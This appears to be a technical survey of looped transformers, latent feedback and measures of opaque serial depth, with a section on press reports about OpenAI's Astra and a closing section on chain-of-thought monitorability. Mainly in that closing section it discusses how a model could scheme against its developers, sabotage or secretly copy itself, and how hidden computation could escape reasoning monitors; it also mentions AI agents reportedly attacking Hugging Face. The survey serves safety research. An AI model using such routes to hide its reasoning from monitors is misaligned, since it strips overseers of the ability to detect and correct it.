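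Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, ran the model on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The second pass through the layers roughly doubled the peak memory that attention needed, and long agent tasks failed. Processing the prompt in smaller pieces allowed prompts 2.7 times as long.

The 2.6-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times, which makes 192 layer-steps per token, about 50% more than in Llama 3.1 405B. A learned gate can select an earlier pass as the source of the model's output, but the released software still computes all four passes.

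Ouro needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with ten billion parameters. It is also slow for its size. At two bytes per parameter, an H100 takes about 1.6 milliseconds to read the weights once and 6.3 milliseconds to read them four times. Starting each matrix multiplication takes 4 microseconds by Erdil's figure, which adds another 3.1 milliseconds over 192 layers. The total is about 9 milliseconds per token, compared with a little over 2 for a single pass.

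### Choosing the number of loops while the model runs

Nanbeige always makes two passes. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model called Huginn that can use a different number each time. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight stored layers. The first two prepare the input, the middle four form the loop, and the last two prepare the prediction. If *e* is the output of the first two layers, the loop updates a state *s* as follows:

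*s*₁ = *R*(*e*, *s*₀)

*s*₂ = *R*(*e*, *s*₁)

and so on, where *R* is the four-layer block and *s*₀ is random. Supplying *e* again in every loop keeps the input from fading as the state changes. With *r* loops the depth is 2 + 4*r* + 2, so 32 loops give 132 layers.

Geiping and colleagues picked the number of loops at random for each training step, with an average of about 32. To save memory and computation, they sent gradients back through only the last eight loops. The model also stored few enough weights for each GPU to hold a full copy, which made training simpler because the researchers didn't have to split individual layers between GPUs.

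Looping introduced new ways for training to fail. In the first attempt, repeated mixing made the vectors at all positions nearly identical, and the loss stopped improving. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt, which normalized both the input and output of each sublayer and used a lower learning rate, succeeded and ran for about 750 billion tokens without notable loss spikes.

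The finished model depended on its loops. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 35 to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the answers. On a set of science questions, its accuracy leveled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, but only after about 32 loops when the prompt contained 25 to 50. This is consistent with the earlier theoretical result that depth helps most when a model has to work something out from its prompt.

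It is less clear how quickly easier tasks stop benefiting from more loops. Geiping and colleagues write that accuracy on HellaSwag gets near its peak with only eight loops, but their results table shows 45% with eight loops and 65% with 32.

Huginn's developers also compared it with a version that ran the middle block only once, after training both on 180 billion tokens. The looped version solved 9 to 10% of the GSM8K problems, and the single-pass version solved about 2%. But training the looped version took about nine times as much arithmetic per token, so the comparison shows that looping can improve results but not that it is the best use of the computation.

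Another approach varies the number of loops from token to token. In Mixture-of-Recursions, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2025, a small router sends each token through the shared layers once, twice or three times. Easy tokens leave early, so the model can train on more text with the same compute. Ordinary transformers did better at the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters. At larger sizes, Mixture-of-Recursions matched and often beat them, though the results were very close at the largest training budget.

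### How much a loop is worth

Judging looping as a way to add depth requires comparing it with adding different layers for the same amount of computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) makes this comparison in 116 training runs. Every model in the main experiment ran 20 layers in sequence. The ordinary model had 20 different layers, while the looped models had two layers at each end and, between them, a shared block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times, respectively.

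They then fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of text:

equivalent parameters = (parameters used once) + *r*^φ × (parameters in the loop)

Here *r* is the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the repetitions would add nothing. The measured value was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

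| Times the block runs | Cost in single passes | Worth in different blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.6 |

In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. At equal training compute, two loops raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.06 nats and eight loops by 0.09 to 0.12. The gap did not close for a four-loop model trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest other runs.

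The averaging account of depth offers a possible explanation, since a repeated layer is likely to make similar errors each time.

The exponent depends on the design. Passing several parallel streams between loops, a form of hyper-connections, raised it to 0.65, which makes four loops worth about 2.5 different blocks. The ordinary model in that comparison did not get the same improvement, so the figure may somewhat overstate the benefit of looping. Sending gradients through only the later loops, as in Huginn, lowered the exponent to 0.38.

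*Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) also found that such connections help. Looped models with them kept up with ordinary models that had nearly twice the parameters, while plain looped models fell behind. Longer training widened the gap for the plain design. The perplexity of a plain looped model with 136 million parameters was at first 0.20 higher than that of an ordinary model with 238 million, and 0.41 higher after 100 billion tokens.

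A power law also implies that more loops always help, which seems too optimistic. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) found that a formula with a finite ceiling better predicted the results for untested loop counts. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested up to 32 loops in models with 70 and 100 million parameters. Gains shrank as the number of loops grew, and at very high counts the models got worse or became unstable.

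Ekbote and colleagues found that looping the whole stack usually gave the best model for a given number of parameters, but looping only the middle layers was better when training compute was limited. They also gave each loop its own small adjustments to the shared weights. At 300 million parameters, these adjustments added only 1 to 4% to the parameter count outside the embeddings and improved results with four or more loops. But a model with twice as many distinct layers and 51% more parameters was still better at similar training compute.

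One of their comparisons seems to favor looping even when judged by computation. Models with two loops needed less training computation to reach a given loss than ordinary models of the same size trained on twice as much text per parameter. However, developers who train a small model on that much text already accept using more training computation to keep it small. An ordinary model with more layers might also have used the computation better.

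### The stronger case in mixture-of-experts models

The best evidence for looping comes from mixture-of-experts models. *SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compared looped and ordinary models with nearly the same arithmetic per token, stored parameters and cache size. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, for a depth of 18. To offset the second pass's extra computation, the researchers reduced the model's width to 1,056, and restored the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer to 288.

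The looped models had lower loss at every size tested, up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters. They needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss, according to the fitted curves. Looping the middle layers twice worked better than looping them three or four times. *SMELT* reports that Gao and colleagues also found two passes best in models with 6 and 20 billion parameters.

These savings can't be attributed to repeating weights alone, because the looped models were also deeper and narrower. The most informative comparison would be with an ordinary model that has 18 different layers, a width of 1,056 and 192 experts per layer. It would have about the same arithmetic and total parameters as the looped model in the example, which has 12 different layers with 288 experts each. Both models would have 3,456 experts in total.

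*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) came closer to that comparison by testing eight layers run twice against 16 different ones. According to *SMELT*, using mixture-of-experts layers reduced the penalty for looping, but the looped mixture-of-experts model still had a higher loss than the ordinary one, which stored more parameters. Together, the two studies suggest that two passes are a reasonable choice for a large model, but give little reason to expect many more.

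Average loss may again fail to reflect an advantage in reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues found in 2025 that looped models predicted text worse than ordinary models using the same amount of arithmetic, but did disproportionately well on reasoning tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues looked for this effect on math word problems and simple reasoning tasks and found no consistent difference. Their models were small, and they consider the question unresolved.

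### When hidden computation can grow with the text

Looping within a token still leaves a fixed limit on depth. A model that runs its 22 layers twice can't have a chain of hidden steps longer than 44 layers, however long the answer is. If each pass has its own cache, the second pass at one token can read what the second pass stored at earlier tokens, but the first pass can't. Results can return to the bottom of the stack only as written tokens, as in an ordinary transformer.

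Sharing the cache between loops can remove this limit. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tested a cache with a fixed number of slots, in which later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. Suppose a model runs ten loops with five slots. Loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. At the next token, loop 1 reads the first slot, which holds the result of the previous token's loop 6. The model can build on that result for five more loops, and loop 6 then stores the new result where loop 1 of the following token will read it.

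Each token can therefore add five loops to one chain of computation. With Huginn's 32 loops and four slots, loop 1 reads what loop 29 stored at earlier tokens, so each new token can add 28 loops, or 112 layers. After 100 tokens, the chain could be more than 11,000 layers long without any of its results passing through the text. The model would still have to write the 100 tokens, but they could be filler. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the cache makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests.

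Huginn was trained without cache sharing, so it had no chance to learn to use shared slots for long hidden calculations. When cache sharing was added after training, the model scored no lower on a chat benchmark with four slots than with a full cache. This shows that cache sharing can work in practice, but the benchmark didn't test whether Huginn did any long hidden calculation. A model trained with shared slots might learn to do so.

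The effect depends on which loop reads from which. In the parallel loop transformers that Ekbote and colleagues studied, later loops reuse the cache from the first loop, so information still moves only upward. These models also start each later loop from the previous token's state in the loop below:

input to loop *n* = this token's embedding + the previous token's output from loop *n* − 1

The previous token's outputs already exist, so all the loops for a new token can run at the same time, which removes most of the added delay. Hidden computation still can't grow with the text, because a result moves up one loop with each token and stops at the last loop. The original version lost much of the benefit of looping, but Ekbote and colleagues recovered it by normalizing the two parts of the input separately before combining them.

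Another way to carry hidden results forward is to feed the vector from the top layer back into the first layer at the next token. No layer has to run twice. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a study from Microsoft, combined that vector with the embedding of the token the model had just chosen:

next input = (*W* × top vector) ⊙ σ(*V* × token embedding)

*W* and *V* are learned matrices. The function σ turns the second part into numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two parts entry by entry, so the token determines how much of each entry in the first part is kept. This takes two small matrix multiplications per token, less than 1% of the model's arithmetic.

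Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't increase the total number of sequential steps in a long answer. An ordinary 16-layer model that writes 500 tokens also runs 8,000 layers in sequence. But the ordinary model must pass its results through a written token every 16 layers, while the full-bandwidth model can carry a whole vector from one token to the next. Feedback therefore extends the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text from 16 layers to as many as 8,000.

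| Design | Vectors that can return to earlier layers | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | All layers once |
| Loops with separate caches | None, once the token's loops are finished | All layer-steps for one token |
| Parallel loops | Only as input to a higher loop | All loops once, spread over several tokens |
| Early loops read later loops' cache | Results from later loops at previous tokens | Grows with the text |
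| Full-bandwidth transformer | Top vector of the previous token | Grows with the text |

Training such a model is harder because each position depends on the finished result at the previous one. To keep processing all positions in parallel, Wang and colleagues ran the whole text through the model up to three times, feeding the top vectors from each pass into the next. Three passes train only two consecutive steps of feedback. The feedback remained stable over much longer texts, but the models had little direct training in calculations that continue across hundreds of tokens.

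One-billion-parameter models with this design matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also wrote shorter reasoning in some tests, but this effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) confirms that a similar design adds almost no computation per generated token, but requires extra passes during training and when processing a prompt. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also feeds back the outputs of individual sublayers.

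Developers have reasons to want latent feedback even if it makes a model harder to monitor. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) notes that a vector can keep several continuations open, while a written token commits the model to one. Feedback could also help with tasks such as tracking a changing state through a long text, where the number of steps needed grows with the length of the input.

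### The reports about OpenAI's Astra

Looped transformers came to wide attention on September 1, 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, used recurrent depth. According to the story, the technique improved Astra's performance but would leave less of its thinking visible.

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several safety researchers reacted with alarm. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless." He noted that investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out how OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging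 Face in July.

Some of the researchers worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X by September 2 that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4." He said he was replying to keep confused reporting from starting a race toward models nobody can monitor. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes in *Astra*, Pachocki conceded that monitoring through written reasoning was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

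Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had a particular reason to address the subject. He had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for such a report to the EU's AI Office.

Some of the coverage overstated what looping does. Looped models such as Nanbeige and Huginn can write out their reasoning as ordinary models can, although Kahn writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. The loops add hidden computation before each token, as additional layers would. Kahn also writes that looping can match ordinary models with 50 to 90% less computing power, but the experiments above showed much smaller savings or none in comparisons at equal compute.

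OpenAI has not officially confirmed that Astra loops its layers. The closest thing to confirmation is Kahn's report that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki's statement about depth could describe either a looped model or one with a larger number of ordinary layers.

The statement limits Astra's depth only relative to GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never published. If the leaked figure of about 120 layers for GPT-4 is right, Astra has between 60 and 240, counting repeats. That range would allow 120 layers run twice, 48 layers run four times, 240 different layers, or an ordinary stack of 93 like Kimi K3's. It would rule out 80 layers run four times, and anything like the hundreds of loops that some critics feared would be far outside it. If GPT-4 had fewer layers than the leak suggests, the upper limit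 would be lower.

It is also unclear whether the limit covers computation that continues from one token to the next. Pachocki was probably describing a single forward pass, since the number of sequential steps in a whole answer depends on its length, even for GPT-4. A model could stay within a factor of two on each pass and still build a much longer chain of hidden computation by sharing its cache between loops or feeding vectors back. Nothing public shows that Astra does either. In outside tests, it was unusually good at calculating without written reasoning, but better training could also explain this.

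*'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) covered the model's release on September 3. On the same day, Kahn reported that Pachocki had promised more details of its architecture. By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published the number of layers or loops, or how the cache works. The cache design matters as much as the layer and loop counts because it determines whether a limit on depth per token also limits hidden computation over a whole answer.

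## Calculating and projecting the serial steps in one forward pass

A layer count is a poor measure of depth for models with loops, feedback or linear attention, so researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research have proposed counting individual operations instead. By Redwood's count, the longest hidden chain of operations in a large dense transformer grew only about threefold between GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 405B. Redwood projects that this length will double every three to four years. The relationship it uses between model size and depth fits published models fairly well, but active parameter counts have grown far more slowly than the projection assumes.

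### Two definitions of hidden depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced opaque serial depth in March 2026. They treat a model as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as a square root to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so gates that can run in parallel don't add to it.

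Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a lookup table with the right output for every possible input could compute any model's function in relatively few steps. Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but the depth of any correct circuit is an upper limit on the depth of the shallowest. All the figures below are such upper limits or estimates of them.

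Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't cross a point where the model produces something people can read, usually a token. For an ordinary model, this is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed Redwood's version, called NLS depth. The name is short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Their main contribution is a test for which points count as readable. A point passes only if it meets all these conditions:

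- the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images
- virtually all its possible outputs got their meaning from that pretraining, so a developer can't add a private vocabulary
- the developer hasn't changed the model to treat the outputs as some other kind of data
- training doesn't send gradients back through the outputs

A developer can check these conditions before training starts, given the architecture, the training plan and the way the model will run. Because the conditions don't depend on the text the model later produces, its NLS depth stays the same even if its chain of thought turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a number that can inform the decision to train a model at all.

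NLS depth also applies to whole systems. A system of agents that exchange text, or store notes in text, is no deeper than a single forward pass. If the agents pass internal vectors to one another instead, the system is as deep as the longest chain those vectors form.

### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared

Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 layers, has three published depths:

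| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, automatic calculator | 5,728 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand | 4,490 |
| Sheffield and colleagues, by hand | 1,954 |

The differences come entirely from the counting method. For a typical layer of this model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 169 steps and Sheffield and colleagues count 73. Normalization explains much of the gap. Gemma 3 normalizes the vector four times per layer, not counting normalization inside attention, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 17 steps each time, or 68 in total. Sheffield and colleagues calculate most of the normalization factors in parallel with the neighboring matrix multiplications, so these calculations add almost nothing to the longest path.

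Their gates are also more powerful. A gate can apply any function to two 32-bit values, so it can multiply two numbers by fixed weights and add the results in one step. Gemma 3 works with 16-bit numbers, so two of them fit into one input. The automatic calculator follows the program as written and misses many shortcuts, so its results are about 28% higher than the same team's hand calculations.

The two groups also disagree about what is readable. Some experimental models feed a weighted mixture of several likely tokens into the next pass instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because pretraining never included such inputs. If a model reasoned in mixtures for 1,000 steps, its depth would be about 1,000 times greater under Sheffield and colleagues' rule.

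A real example is DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a block of text and revises all of it up to 48 times, passing both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic calculator and got 608,016 serial steps if the material passed between revisions is unreadable and 23,571 if it is readable, compared with 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which Google based it. They could restrict each vector to its few most likely tokens without hurting performance, which supports the lower figure. Under Redwood's test, however, the vectors still make DiffusionGemma a high-depth model.

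Ratios between models are more informative than the raw numbers, provided that the same method produced the numbers for both models. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

Even then, step counts are comparable only if the settings match. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters, and inferred that MoE models are probably shallower. But the MoE calculation used 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while the Gemma calculation used 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens. Engels and colleagues used the same text length throughout and calculated 21,235 steps for the MoE version of Gemma 4, but only 13,750 for the larger dense version. Choosing the experts may add many steps to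 the count.

### Why a long sum takes few steps

A gate combines only two numbers, so adding up a long list takes several steps. With eight numbers, four gates add them in pairs, two gates add the four results, and one gate adds the remaining two, which makes three steps. Each step halves the list, so a sum of *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps. A thousand numbers take 10 steps and a million take 20.

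Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum with one term for every number in the input vector, and all the outputs can be calculated side by side. In GPT-3, where the vector has 12,288 numbers, adding the terms in parallel pairs takes 14 steps. GPUs add numbers in longer sequences, so the count measures the shortest possible chain of dependent operations, not running time.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a context of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate

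NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. The factor of 4 accounts for four matrix multiplications done in sequence: into attention, out of attention, into the feed-forward network and out of it. The term with *S* comes from attention's weighted sum over all positions in the text.

Of the 17 steps, 7 come from comparing a query with a key, which means summing about 128 products. The feed-forward network's second matrix multiplies a vector four times as long as the other matrices do, which adds 2 steps. The remaining 8 cover normalization, nonlinear functions and other small operations.

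The formula gives these figures for three dense models at their full context length:

| Model | Layers | Width | Context | Steps per layer | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,024 | 44 + 10 + 17 = 71 | 3,408 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 56 + 11 + 17 = 84 | 8,064 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 131,072 | 56 + 17 + 17 = 90 | 11,340 |

For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, very close to the detailed count of 1,954.

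From GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 405B, the parameter count grew 270-fold and NLS depth grew 3.3-fold. Most of the increase in depth came from having 2.6 times as many layers. Doubling the width adds only four steps per layer, and doubling the context length adds one. GPT-3's NLS depth would rise by just 7% if it had Llama's context, which is 64 times as long. The layer count is therefore a good guide to NLS depth for ordinary transformers. DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers, has roughly 5,200 steps, about two thirds of GPT-3's total.

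### Cases the formula doesn't cover

The model card *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, of which 24 use full attention and 69 use linear attention. In the most straightforward implementation, a linear layer would update its fixed-size state one token at a time. The update for the millionth token would have to wait for all the earlier ones, so the chain of serial steps would be as long as the text.

However, the update is a linear operation on the state, so a circuit can merge updates in pairs before applying them, just as it adds numbers in pairs. A million updates then take 20 rounds. Each round takes more steps than an addition because it multiplies matrices. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) assumes a state of 128 × 128 numbers for each attention head. Multiplying two matrices of that size takes about 8 steps, one to form the products and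 seven to add them up. The 20 rounds therefore take about 160 steps, compared with 20 for ordinary attention's sum over the text.

By this rough calculation, linear attention raises Kimi K3's NLS depth from 8,300 to about 18,000. A more careful count must come out slightly lower, since Sheffield and colleagues put every open reasoning model at 17,000 or less. They consider K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if it came from more layers.

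DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 61 layers but an unusually high NLS depth, because mHC, its method for mixing parallel residual streams, rescales a small matrix in a 20-round loop before each of the 122 sublayers. Sheffield and colleagues count 100 steps per loop, or 12,200 in total.

Each loop takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out meaningful reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition. Gates with 256-bit inputs would fix this case, because two such inputs hold exactly 16 32-bit numbers and a single gate could therefore replace an entire loop. But larger gates could also replace small learned parts of a network, which would require further changes to the definition.

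Ignoring the loops shortens the longest path by only 25%, because the sublayers run in parallel with the loops. The remaining path therefore has at least 9,150 steps, while the formula gives 5,400 for a model of this shape. DeepSeek's compressed attention, which has to select the entries it reads, probably accounts for much of the difference.

A looped model runs its whole stack *k* times per token, which multiplies the depth by *k* as long as each loop has its own cache. GLM-5.4's partial loop adds about 36% to the depth.

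OpenAI's factor-of-two comparison between Astra and GPT-4 is the kind of ratio Sheffield and colleagues recommend, but it still allows a larger increase in depth from one OpenAI model to the next. They consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

### A projection from compute to depth

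To project how fast ordinary transformers will deepen, Sheffield and colleagues combine three premises:

1. NLS depth grows as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26. This is a fit to open models.
2. Active parameters grow as the square root of training compute. This comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion.
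3. The training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year. This is the historical trend according to Epoch AI.

Fivefold growth in compute implies that active parameters grow by √5, or 2.24 times, a year. Rounding the exponent for depth to 1/4, Sheffield and colleagues get

2.24^(1/4) = 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

Depth therefore grows by 22% a year and doubles about every three and a half years. The combined exponent of 1/8 is close to the compute^0.12 that Fahim and Karim proposed, but their derivation is flawed, so the agreement is not real evidence for 1/8.

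The exponent of 0.26 means that models twice as deep have about 14 times as many active parameters. In a dense model, the parameter count is proportional to depth times the square of width, so width must grow as the parameter count to the power 0.37. Developers who follow this pattern make larger models both deeper and wider, but increase width faster.

### Depth does follow active parameters, loosely

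Layer counts provide a simple test of the link between active parameters and depth, because the number of steps per layer varies little among ordinary transformers. Starting from GPT-3, which has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, the prediction for a model with *A* billion active parameters is

layers = 96 × (*A* / 175)^0.26

| Model | Active parameters | Predicted layers | Actual layers |
|---|---|---|---|
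| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B | 64 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 119 | 126 |
| Kimi K3 | 104B | 84 | 93 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 28 | 48 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22B | 56 | 94 |
| Step-5 Preview | 27B | 59 | 92 |

The predictions are good for the top three models and poor for the bottom three. Of the 23 models other than GPT-3 in the earlier table of layer counts, 18 are within 20% of the prediction. Guessing 76 layers for every model would put 13 within 20%, so knowing the active parameter count helps, but less than the best examples suggest. The test is also somewhat easy to pass, since several models share a layout and some were probably part of the original fit.

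Comparing pairs of models from the same developer shows roughly how uncertain the exponent is. DeepSeek's two V4 models imply an exponent of 0.26, the same as the fit. Xiaomi's two MiMo models imply 0.37, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra imply only 0.13. The small test models in *mHC* (2025), also from DeepSeek, imply 0.48, going from 12 layers with 0.6 billion active parameters to 30 layers with 4.1 billion.

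Kimi K3 fits the trend well only when depth is measured in layers. Its linear attention roughly doubles the number of steps per layer, so it is far above the trend in NLS depth.

### Active parameters did not follow compute

The yearly growth rate greatly overestimates the depth of past models. Starting from GPT-3's 96 layers in 2020, growth of 1.22 times a year would have produced models with about 215 layers in 2024 and 320 in 2026. The deepest ordinary stack in the table has 126 layers for 2024 and 93 for 2026.

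The link between depth and active parameters can't account for most of this error. Fivefold annual growth over six years multiplies compute by about 15,600, which should multiply active parameters by 125. Models in 2026 would then have 22 trillion active parameters, but Kimi K3 has 104 billion, the most of any MoE model in the table.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro lets us separate the causes. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took 3.2 × 10²³ operations. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 31 times as many. DeepSeek's compute was therefore far below the fivefold trend, which describes the industry's largest training runs.

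Even with the compute DeepSeek actually used, the square-root rule overestimates V4-Pro's active parameters by a factor of 20. For 31 times the compute, the rule predicts 5.6 times the active parameters, or about 970 billion, and the fit predicts 150 layers for a model that size. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 61 layers.

Part of that error comes from using GPT-3 as the starting point. The Chinchilla study recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 used fewer than two. With the same compute, a model that followed the recommendation would have had 51 billion parameters. GPT-3 was 3.4 times too large by this standard, so growth measured from it looks slower than it should.

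The remaining factor of 5.8 comes from V4-Pro's smaller number of active parameters. A dense model that followed the recommendation with V4-Pro's compute would have about 284 billion parameters, all of them active. V4-Pro is an MoE model that stores 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on about 670 tokens per active parameter.

DeepMind derived the Chinchilla rule from dense models, and the dense Llama 3.1 405B came much closer to it. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, for which the rule gives roughly 580 billion parameters. MoE designs depart from the rule because they let developers add experts and training text without increasing the computation per token.

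Closed models could have followed the projection more closely, but OpenAI's statement about Astra is the only direct check. If GPT-4 had 120 layers in 2023, as the leaks suggest, growth of 22% a year would give about 220 by 2026, just inside OpenAI's factor of two.

### Scenarios to 2030

How fast active parameters will grow is therefore the main uncertainty for ordinary transformers. The scenarios below start in 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 93 layers, 104 billion active parameters and a context of a million tokens. To keep the comparison simple, the step counts assume ordinary attention in every layer.

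| Scenario | Change by 2030 | Layers in sequence | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 93 | 8,300 |
| Slow growth | Active parameters double to 208 billion | 111 | 10,300 |
| Fast growth | Active parameters grow 2.24-fold a year, to 2.6 trillion | 215 | 20,900 |
| One doubling by looping | The model runs its whole stack twice | 186 | 16,600 |
| Hidden-state recurrence | The top vector returns to the first layer for 1,000 tokens | 93,000 | 8.3 million |

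Recent MoE models provide some support for both growth scenarios. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, the highest active parameter count among the MoE models in the table rose from 37 to 104 billion, nearly doubling each year. If that continued, depth would reach about 180 layers by 2030. But the rise depends on Kimi K3 alone, since no model from another developer has more than 52 billion active parameters. The fast scenario would also require 25 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3, which would be impractical for most uses without much cheaper hardware.

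The uncertainty in the exponent matters mostly when growth is fast. With the exponents from the Nemotron and MiMo pairs, the fast scenario gives about 140 to 310 layers, while the slow scenario gives about 100 to 120.

Developers could also abandon the pattern and build deeper models. Vegesna and Dahal argue for this in *Computational depth is all you need* (2026) and propose working toward networks with ten million layers. They use the logit lens to estimate how much of a model's depth affects its prediction. Increasing this depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, and they project that it would make training 3.1 times as efficient at 10²⁶.

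That projection assumes a million times more compute than their measured result used. Their language models also kept improving up to 128 layers, but the width was fixed, so the deeper models had more parameters too. If a threefold gain did appear at full scale, it would be enough to change how developers divide a budget between depth and width, even though deeper models generate output more slowly.

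Looping can raise depth much faster than growth in size. Running the stack twice doubles the depth, which would otherwise take 14 times as many active parameters, according to the fit. A developer could also combine the two. Running the slow scenario's 111 layers twice would give a depth of 222, slightly more than in the fast scenario.

Hidden-state recurrence increases depth far more because it multiplies depth by the number of tokens. The example assumes 1,000 steps, but reasoning models often write far more tokens than that. At 22% growth a year, ordinary transformers would take about 34 years to become 1,000 times as deep.

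## What limited depth implies for reasoning that is never written down

Depth limits what a model can work out in one forward pass, so many safety researchers expect that a model with an elaborate plan against its developers would have to write some of it down, where a monitor could read it. The evidence supports this for long plans that a model has to work out from scratch. But models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, even though their depth has barely changed, and some kinds of scheming may need little new reasoning.

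### The necessity argument

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It rests on four premises:

1. The most serious harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, take long reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones.
2. One forward pass has room for only a few such steps.
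3. Results can return to the early layers only through written tokens, so longer reasoning has to use the chain of thought as its working memory.
4. People can read the chain of thought, because models learn from human text and by default keep using words as humans do.

If all four conditions hold, a model can't carry out a difficult scheme without leaving readable evidence. Scheming here means pretending to share the overseers' goals while working toward different ones.

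The third premise is the most secure because it follows from the design of an ordinary transformer, but it fails for models that feed internal vectors back to their early layers. Korbak and colleagues are more cautious about the other premises. They call it an open question whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, and they note that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings.

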